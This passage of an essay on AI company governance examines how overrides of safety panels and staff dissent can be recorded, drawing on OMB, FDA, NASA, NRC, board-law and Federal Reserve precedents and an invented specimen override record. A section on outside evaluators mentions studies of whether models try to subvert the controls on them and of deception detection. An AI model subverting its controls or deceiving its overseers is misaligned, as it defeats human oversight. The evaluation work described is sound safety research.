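In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies that use these systems must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

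An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its setting, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must keep a central list of waivers and report them to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary.

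For example, a veterans' hospital might use AI to spot patients at risk of suicide. If switching it off for two months of testing would leave those patients with no screening, the first ground would probably apply. The second ground is looser, because an agency can describe almost any delay as an impediment to something critical. Much depends on whether the determination names the operation and estimates the delay.

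This is a waiver rather than an override because no reviewer has refused anything, but the paperwork has two features the British letters lack. Each determination must cover one system in one setting, so an agency can't exempt a whole category of software with a single signature. A new chief AI officer can also use the central list to find every exemption a predecessor granted. In a company without such a list, a waiver can stay in force after everyone who knew about it has left.

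The chief AI officer's position is more awkward because the officer both promotes the agency's use of AI and decides when to waive its safeguards. A British accounting officer has to obtain the minister's signature, but a chief AI officer can assess the risk, grant the exemption and write the summary alone.

Each agency publishes its own summary, so a government-wide count of waivers would require combining them. A low count would not prove much, because an agency needs no waiver if it decides that a system is not high-impact, or if the system is a small pilot project that meets the memorandum's conditions for exemption. A measure of how often agencies avoid the minimum practices would have to include these cases as well.

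### Signed memos at the Food and Drug Administration

The most detailed public override records probably come from American drug regulation. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the main documents behind the decision within 30 days. These documents must describe any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. The law also bars managers from changing a reviewer's scientific review once it is final. A senior official who disagrees therefore has to write a separate memo, and outsiders can read both.

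In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy over her reviewers' objections. Patients with the disease lack dystrophin, a muscle protein, and in 12 treated patients its average level rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal. Woodcock thought the increase was reasonably likely to help patients, but her reviewers thought it was too small. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed within the agency, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand.

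The published file includes Woodcock's reasons, Unger's appeal, Califf's decision and a report by the head of the agency's internal dispute board. Outsiders learned from the report that Woodcock had been unusually involved from an early stage and had raised the manufacturer's need for money to continue its research. She probably wouldn't have mentioned this in a memo defending the approval. It came out because Unger's appeal led a third person to examine how the decision had been made. The agency also required a further trial to confirm that the drug worked. The manufacturer missed the original 2021 deadline, and the drug stayed on the market.

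Peter Marks signed two memos on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2023 and 2024. In June 2023 he approved it for children aged four and five, against his staff's recommendation. An earlier trial had missed its goal for movement, but the youngest children seemed to do better, and the treatment made their muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. The staff doubted that the protein predicted any real benefit. The FDA required a larger trial to settle the question.

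That trial also missed its main goal, but in 2024 Marks relied on its other results to widen the approval. His reviewers had argued that when a trial misses its main goal, its other results can suggest a benefit but not establish one. Because both memos are public, readers can compare what Marks expected of the larger trial in 2023 with how he treated its result a year later. Companies have good reason to keep all the override records for a product together so that readers can make the same kind of comparison.

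**Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, 2025.** Vinay Prasad, who succeeded Marks, overruled reviewers in the other direction when they supported approving the vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. In May 2025 the agency limited it to people over 64 and to younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. In a memo that became public some weeks later, Prasad wrote that most people by then had some immunity and that he considered the benefit for healthy younger people uncertain. His decision was not an override in the usual sense, because it restricted a product instead of releasing one, but it shows why the duty to write a memo should cover both kinds of decision. If a company's chief executive can quietly block a release that the panel has approved, the company's records will be incomplete.

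None of these memos prevented the decision it explained, and several of the decisions remain in dispute, but the memos let critics argue about the actual evidence. A doctor who thinks Marks was wrong can point to the trial result he relied on and say why it is weak. By contrast, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell who had made the decision.

### Two duties to explain a rejected recommendation

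Smaller organisations may find these files excessive. Two more modest rules ask only for an explanation when someone rejects a specialist's advice.

European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the handling of personal information. Regulators' guidance recommends that an organisation record its reasons for not following the officer's advice. The law does not quite require this, although it protects the officer from dismissal or punishment for doing the job. These reasons usually stay in the organisation's files unless a regulator asks for them.

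The UK Corporate Governance Code goes further on a narrower question. A listed company's audit committee recommends which outside firm should audit the accounts. If the board of directors rejects that choice, the annual report should include a statement from the committee explaining its recommendation, along with the board's reasons for disagreeing. The same explanation should go to shareholders with the papers for their vote on the appointment. (The code works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company may depart from it if it says why.)

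The British rule is the better model for an AI company, because the committee states its own case and the people who read the record can still change the outcome. If directors receive an override record only after the product has reached users, they can criticise the chief executive but can't prevent the release. The two-day wait before an override takes effect is useful only if directors receive the record when the wait begins.

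### Whether having to give reasons changes decisions

The best evidence comes from research on doctors. Antibiotics do nothing for most coughs and colds, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging this in a randomised trial that *JAMA* published in 2016. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months.

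In one group of practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection saw a prompt asking for a written justification. The software put the answer in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". Cancelling the order dismissed the prompt. The researchers also tested suggesting alternative treatments and sending clinicians emails that compared them with their best-performing colleagues. They assigned practices to every combination of the three methods, including none.

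They then counted antibiotic prescriptions at visits where guidelines said the drugs would not help.

| Method | Rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 percentage points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 percentage points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |

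The control practices also improved a good deal, perhaps because every clinician had received some training on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The written justification still made a clear difference, and it left the doctor free to prescribe.

Most of the improvement from written justifications disappeared within 12 months after the interventions stopped, as Linder and colleagues reported in a 2017 follow-up in *JAMA*. The rate of inappropriate prescriptions rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among clinicians who had been writing justifications, while it fell from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent in the control practices. Peer comparison had a more lasting effect. A company should therefore not expect executives to keep reasoning carefully out of habit if it stops requiring them to write down their reasons.

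It is harder to say how far the result applies to executives. A doctor sees several patients with coughs in a day, and the prompt interrupts a routine choice she may not have thought about much. A chief executive who overrides a safety panel has usually thought about it for days. He is also more likely to have staff who can write the justification for him. If they write it, he may never have to face the weak points in his argument.

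The trial also had a clear standard of success, because it counted only prescriptions that went against guidelines. Overrides have no such standard, since nobody can say in advance which ones are mistaken. If requiring written reasons halves overrides but deters good and bad ones equally, the company gets fewer harmful releases but also leaves more mistaken refusals in place. Written reasons improve the ratio of good to bad overrides only if bad ones are harder to justify on paper. That seems likely when the form requires specific numbers, and less likely when it has one large box marked "reasons".

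In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to others. People thought more critically when they knew before making up their minds that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they learned this only after committing themselves, they tended to defend what they had already decided. The chief executive should therefore start the record before he decides, and its readers should include people whose reaction he can't predict. Most of these experiments used students and low stakes, so they are more useful for designing the procedure than for predicting how well it will work.

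### A specimen override record

Here is a record for the clinic assistant, under the rules that let the chief executive override a refusal for 30 days. The people, dates and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Clinic message assistant, version 2.3, file fingerprint ending 7F3A, for 12 named clinics |
| Refusal | Panel vote of 1 March 2027, four to one: "The company may not release the assistant until it misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages." The panel dismissed an appeal on 8 March. |
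| Decision | Release despite the refusal. Signed 10 March 2027; takes effect 15 March. |
| Reasons | The panel has described the risk correctly. These clinics now take a median of three days to open a message. Nurses can open flagged messages within an hour. The harm from the present delay is probably greater than the harm from missed messages. |
| Evidence relied on | Two tests, in which the assistant missed 6 of 200 and 5 of 200 urgent messages; opening times at the 12 clinics in January |
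| Evidence against | Two of the missed messages described chest pain. Neither test included messages in languages other than English. |
| Residual risk accepted | About 22 missed urgent messages in 30 days, possibly 40. These patients may wait longer than they do now if nurses come to rely on the assistant. One of them could die. |
| Owner | Daniel Osei, chief executive. He did not lead the project and his bonus does not depend on it. He owns shares in the company. "I have read the refusal, and I answer for the results of this release." |
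| Conditions | Nurses read every draft reply before sending it and open every unflagged message within three days. Messages in other languages go straight to a nurse. The company counts missed messages every week. |
| Ends early if | The assistant misses more than 5 per cent of urgent messages in any week, or a missed message contributes to serious harm |
| Expiry | 13 April 2027, with no renewal |
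| Review date | 30 March 2027. The panel examines the first two weeks' results. |
| Recipients | Every director, the panel, the engineer who raised the objection, the 12 clinics and the company's internal auditor |
| Attachments | The panel's own statement, the fifth member's dissent, both test reports and all earlier advice on the release |

The residual risk takes the most work to fill in. The two tests give a combined miss rate of 11 in 400, or 2.75 per cent. The 12 clinics receive about 190 urgent messages a week, or roughly 800 in 30 days, so Osei should expect about 22 misses. With only 400 test messages, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent, which gives the figure of 40 misses. Meeting the panel's standard would mean fewer than eight. Osei can then see that he is accepting at least 14 extra missed messages in return for faster replies to nearly 780 other patients.

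The same arithmetic applies to the condition for ending the override early. A weekly limit of 3 per cent is too close to the tested rate. With 190 urgent messages a week, the assistant would exceed it by chance in about two weeks out of five, even if it performed exactly as it had in the tests. A limit of 5 per cent would reduce false alarms to about one week in 25, but a real deterioration would have to be fairly large to end the override.

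Osei quotes the refusal word for word because a paraphrase tends to soften it. A paraphrase such as "The panel raised some concerns about accuracy" would be true but would hide the standard the panel set. The panel also writes its own statement, as Australia's central bank does when the government overrules it. The record goes to the clinics because their nurses have to carry out most of the conditions, and they can't do that properly without knowing what the assistant misses. The sales team will probably dislike this, and some clinics may withdraw.

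A company that makes dozens of overrides a year might find this form too long, but it would be better off finding out why it makes so many than shortening the form.

### Legal exposure and defensive wording

A company lawyer would probably want to delete the sentence "One of them could die." If a patient did die, the family's lawyer could obtain the record and read it to a jury as proof that the chief executive knew of the danger and went ahead.

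This objection is serious, and some evidence supports it. In a study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave several hundred mock jurors descriptions of companies that had sold a product with a known danger. Jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that carefully assesses residual risk and records its conclusion may therefore look more callous than one that never considered the risk.

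People who expect this choose their words accordingly. In 2014 Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by General Motors, investigated why the carmaker took about a decade to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. Some employees told him that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. In a 2008 presentation, the company had advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An override record written in that style would not protect the people who relied on it.

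The cautious wording did not protect General Motors either. The company paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a federal criminal case, and its compensation fund linked the switches to 124 deaths. Vague notes did not change the facts of the crashes, and they made it harder for engineers to connect one crash with another.

In the clinic company's case, deleting the sentence would achieve little, because the family's lawyer could also obtain the test reports and the panel's refusal. Without an override record, the jury would see a clear warning and no sign that anyone had considered it. The record would show them the three-day delays, the conditions and the promise to stop if the results got worse. That might not persuade the jury, but it is a better defence than having no record.

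American courts have also held missing records against directors. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of it. A similar claim against Boeing's directors survived in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Because these cases concern boards that paid too little attention to safety, they are less reassuring for a chief executive who paid attention and decided badly.

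The company can reduce defensive wording by asking for facts that are hard to state vaguely, such as "22 missed messages, possibly 40". Lawyers can check the record for accuracy and give their advice on liability in a separate document, which a court will usually let the company keep private. They should not try to make the whole record confidential by routing it through the legal department. The attempt may fail because the record documents a business decision, and if it succeeds, the company will find it hard to use the record in its own defence.

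A legislature could protect reviewers' candid discussions from use in court and leave the signed override record open. Protecting the record as well would remove much of the reason for naming an owner. Under a similar 2005 law for medicine, American hospitals can send reports of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and lawyers generally can't use those reports in court, but the patient's ordinary medical record remains available.

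Some exposure will remain whatever the company does. A minister who signs a direction risks a hostile committee hearing, while an executive may be sued and lose his job. That will discourage some overrides that would have helped patients. The company can reduce this effect by paying the legal costs of an owner who followed the procedure and reported the evidence honestly, even if the decision turns out badly. It should not cover an owner who left out the chest-pain messages.

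## How to record dissent by members, staff and outside reviewers

The company needs different procedures for recording dissent by panel members, staff and outside reviewers. The override record for the clinic assistant has the fifth panel member's dissent attached, and a copy goes to the engineer who first reported the missed messages. The panel member has a vote, so the minutes need to show how she voted and why. The engineer has no vote and works for the company whose product the objection could delay. An outside tester would have no job there to lose, but would see only what the company chose to show and may have signed a contract that limits what they can publish.

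### Board members

More than thirty American states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association maintains. Under section 8.24(d), a director who is present when the board makes a decision counts as agreeing to it unless she does one of three things:

- She objects at the start of the meeting, or promptly on arriving, to holding it at all.
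- She has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes.
- She gives written notice of it to the person chairing before the meeting ends, or to the company immediately afterwards.

A director who voted in favour cannot use the rule to change her mind later. If the clinic company's directors vote on an override, and one of them says she is uneasy but lets the chair record a unanimous vote, she has legally agreed to the override.

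A recorded dissent protects a director if someone later sues the board over the decision, because it shows that she did not take part in approving it. She still has other duties. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's highest court held a director's estate liable for about $10 million because she had never looked into the family's insurance business while her sons took clients' money from it. The court said that trying to persuade the other directors and having a dissent noted would be enough in most cases, but that a director might sometimes also have to consult a lawyer or take other steps to stop the wrongdoing.

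Delaware's rule is much narrower. Section 174 makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and share buybacks for six years. A director who was absent or disagreed can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes at the time, or immediately after learning of the decision. Under section 174(b), a director who has to pay can recover part of the money from those who voted for the payment. Section 174 doesn't cover the release of an AI model, and Delaware has no general rule that treats silent directors as agreeing. But in a lawsuit over a release, the minutes would probably be the best evidence of who had opposed it.

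The clinic panel is not a board of directors, so neither law covers its members, but the company could still copy the model rule. The rule requires members to take a position before the meeting ends and prevents them from claiming after an accident that they had opposed the release all along. Dissenters should write their own entries, since whoever takes the minutes usually reports to management.

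The drawback is that the record will overstate support, because some people with doubts will stay quiet. The chair can reduce this by having members write down their votes and reasons before anyone speaks. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students judged which of three lines matched another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about 37 per cent of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they did so roughly a quarter as often. Matching lines is very different from judging a medical product, but the result suggests that one member's dissent makes it easier for others to disagree.

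Formal dissents are rare even where the minutes are detailed. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyses the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 per cent of the issues they discussed. In 99 per cent of cases managers gave them a single option. But directors asked for more information or an update on 8 per cent of issues, and took the initiative on another 8 per cent or so. In 63 per cent of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's position.

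A company that counts only votes will miss most of what its reviewers do. The panel's minutes should also record changes the team made under pressure and requests for more tests. The Israeli figures are also limited, because a chief executive who expects to lose can withdraw a proposal before the meeting, and the minutes would not show it.

### How staff dissent at NASA

NASA has a formal dissent process for staff who disagree with a decision and want someone more senior to look at it. It dates from the years after the agency lost two space shuttles, the first of them Challenger, which managers launched in 1986 over engineers' objections. The rules give a team member three choices: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and dissent formally. A formal dissent then works as follows:

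1. The dissenter and the people who made the decision write a joint memo. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. The manager decides and gives the dissenter a written answer, which goes into the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal upwards, as far as the NASA Administrator.

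In an urgent case the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.

The joint memo is the best part of the process because each side has to state the other's position in terms the other accepts. Many disputes probably end when the two sides find they were relying on different data. However, writing the memo takes up the dissenter's time, and some people will find it hard to draft a document with a manager who outranks them.

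In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor signed the flight readiness papers with their objections written on them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

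Discovery returned safely in July, but that does not settle who was right, since even a launch with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster usually goes well. The papers show that the dispute was about losing a shuttle, which Griffin was willing to risk, and that the dissenters did not think he was gambling with the crew's lives. A record of only the two votes against launch would have suggested a much more alarming dispute.

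### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one procedure for dissent from draft decisions and another for dissent from decisions it has already made. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a non-concurrence, which goes with the draft to the manager who will sign it. After the agency has taken a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. Three people review the challenge, including one from a list the employee proposes.

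| | NASA formal dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any team member | An employee who disagrees with a draft document | Any employee |
| Who must answer | The next level of management | The manager responsible for the document | A senior manager, after the three-person panel reports |
| By when | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | Before the agency issues the document | A target of about 120 days |
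| Appeal | Up to the Administrator | The employee can file a differing professional opinion | To the agency's most senior manager |
| What becomes public | Nothing automatically | The form, if the employee wants this and it holds no protected information | A short summary; the full file on the same terms |
| How many | NASA publishes no regular count | Perhaps a dozen or so a year | A handful a year |

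The NRC figures are rough estimates based on how the agency numbers its cases. The NRC has about 3,000 employees, so even 20 filings would be one for every 150 people. Either staff settle most disagreements informally or many think filing isn't worth the trouble.

Michael Peck, the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures after geologists discovered a fault near the plant. In early 2012 he filed a non-concurrence about how the agency was handling the new earthquake risk. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed with him, a senior manager rejected his opinion in May 2014, and his appeal failed that September.

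Peck may well have been wrong about the fault, and several experienced colleagues who examined his argument in detail thought he was. But the agency took more than twice its target time to answer him, and the plant kept running throughout. His opinion became public only after the Associated Press obtained it and reported on it in August 2014. If an AI company took ten months to answer a dissent, it might already have replaced the model.

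The non-concurrence is the more useful procedure for AI releases because the person who signs the approval has to read the objection first, and the dissenter's manager can't remove it from the file. The clinic company could require the panel's secretary to attach any engineer's objection to the release file, and require the team to answer it before the panel votes.

Neither procedure removes the fear of punishment. In the NRC's own *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect* (2018), some employees who had filed dissents said managers treated them worse afterwards. It is hard to know how often they were right, because a manager can give many plausible reasons for a poor appraisal. A company can at least compare dissenters' appraisals and promotions over the next two years with those of similar colleagues.

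### Reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can limit access to highly sensitive information. If an employee saw that the group had recommended more safeguards and the model shipped without them, they would know that someone had rejected the advice.

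The promise covers the group's reasoning but does not mention members who disagreed. Because the chair has the final say, the record could show a clear recommendation even if half the members had opposed it. Adding one line for each dissenting member would take OpenAI almost no effort.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in July 2026, says the company will ask staff for criticism of each draft Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive that criticism with the report. After approving the report, they pass both to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors can compare the final report with the staff's criticism. But unless the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves, they see the criticism only after the executives have decided.

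At least 200 employees also receive the complete report. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but they now get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change is understandable, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting suspected breaches of the policy. It introduced the rules internally in February and posted a revised version on 24 March 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision adds ways to report and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including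 those the company could not substantiate.

Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to an analysis of the company's published rules by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies. An engineer who thinks a release complies with every rule but is still a mistake has no noncompliance to report, and needs something closer to the NRC's non-concurrence process.

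California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their own managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly progress updates for the person who reported and quarterly updates for directors. The law protects an engineer who warns of a possible mass-casualty cyberattack, but probably not one who argues that an assistant misses too many urgent messages from patients.

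### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why staff pay attention to these limits. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October, reporting that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

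On 8 October the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They denied mishandling sensitive information and said that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", that it had investigated before firing them, and that the firings were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) sets out both accounts. The researchers also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

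Outsiders cannot tell whether the company or the researchers are right without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks dangerous technical details, even if that person also raises good objections. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, concludes more broadly from the case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that companies cannot be trusted to do so. The argument does not depend on the three researchers having done nothing wrong. If colleagues who know little about the case become more cautious, the company loses warnings either way.

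SB 53 would probably not settle the dispute, because an outside safety organisation is not among the recipients it lists. A company could avoid some such disputes by naming an outside body that staff may consult without asking first, and stating what they must not disclose to it. If the company proposes to dismiss someone who has filed a dissent in the previous year, a person outside their chain of command, preferably a director, should review the proposal.

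### Outside reviewers

Outside evaluators could serve as that body, and both companies began bringing them into their offices in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

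The first big report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much that power matters. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

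Readers therefore know how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the evidence implies. Anthropic's reason is serious here, because instructions for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything embarrassing about how the company works. Someone other than Anthropic has to judge each redaction, and a second evaluator who can see the original would be a good candidate.

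Anthropic's policy requires formal reviewers of its Risk Reports to say whether they disagree with a report's main claims and why. They must also say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are material to their disagreements. Anthropic restricts what reviewers publish only to protect confidential information, so they can criticize its conduct during the review. But the policy requires such a review only if a heavily redacted report covers models that can greatly accelerate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

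### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gives each a different task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
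- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

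If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which can halt a release, receives the unredacted report, so it will see any disagreement even if the public does not. This is probably the best feature of the agreement. The agreement's weakness is its ban on publishing results about internal models, since the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

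Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

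The confirmation rule has a fair purpose, because a remark over lunch can be wrong or out of context, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what staff can put on record through Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees who are not on an approved list can contact the evaluators, but Apollo then has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to raise a concern quietly would probably give up at that point.

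Critics told NPR that the evaluators' work was too narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. In September, Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard yet for this kind of evaluation. It said it expects to deepen the arrangements and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Six weeks is a short time to judge a large company's testing, but both sides have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

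OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before it is made public. Software companies have long had similar arrangements. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives the company responsible 90 days before publishing the details. A fixed limit works better than waiting until the company says it is ready, because a deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

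### A published disagreement over a factor of two

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

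Even a gap of 0.03 matters here, because a doubling of the rate of progress is part of the test for the threshold in Anthropic's policy. If the company crosses that threshold, it must, among other things, have an outside reviewer examine any heavily redacted Risk Report on the models concerned. No one can measure research speed to within 0.03. Readers of "roughly two" would ask how the company could tell that it was below the threshold, while readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would assume that it was safely below.

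Both sides had their facts right, but METR objected to the confidence of the public wording, which it could do only because it had seen the private version. The case also shows how a group can record its own doubts. According to Brinsa, METR's November assessment attributes its main estimate to most of the staff who worked on it, so readers can see that the evaluators were not unanimous.

### Whether publicity discourages dissent

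Publishing a dissent might make the dissenter prepare more carefully, but it might also persuade her to say nothing. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its members' votes are public, but for years most members believed nobody kept a full record of their discussions. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that staff had kept transcripts since 1976. The committee then agreed to publish them after a delay of five years.

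Most disagreement on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, did not show up in its votes. Ellen Meade's *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005) compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. Members disagreed about interest rates in about 30 per cent of cases during discussion, but in only about 7.5 per cent of formal votes.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after they learned of the transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also looked for benefits. It used software to sort the language of about 150 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into topics, then compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with longer-serving ones.

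After the change, newer members brought more figures to the discussion of the economy and covered more topics. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to the topics that Greenspan raised. So publicity led to both more preparation and more conformity. Newer members also became more influential, in the sense that others later took up the topics they had raised, and the paper concludes that publicity probably did more good than harm.

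That conclusion is less reassuring for a safety panel. A central bank makes a similar decision about every six weeks and can correct a mistake at the next meeting, so better preparation may justify some loss of debate. A panel deciding whether to publish a model's weights most needs to hear from the one member who has noticed something the others missed. In 1994 the Federal Reserve also began announcing its decisions immediately, which may explain part of the change in how members talked.

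Evidence on naming individual dissenters comes from China, where listed companies have had to disclose since late 2004 when an independent director votes against a proposal, and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied these votes from 2004 to 2012 and compared directors who sat on the same board. Directors who had a stronger reputation or more of their career ahead of them were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more directorships and were less likely to face sanctions from regulators. Investors, lenders and regulators also reacted to the dissents, so they learned something new from the disclosures.

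Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, give a gloomier account of similar data. Directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left, and in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. Dissenters were also more likely to drop out of the market for directorships. The two studies can both be right if dissent helps some directors' reputations and ends the board careers of others. But if people mostly dissent shortly before they leave, a company should not expect named dissents when they would be most useful.

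### Names, delays and arguments

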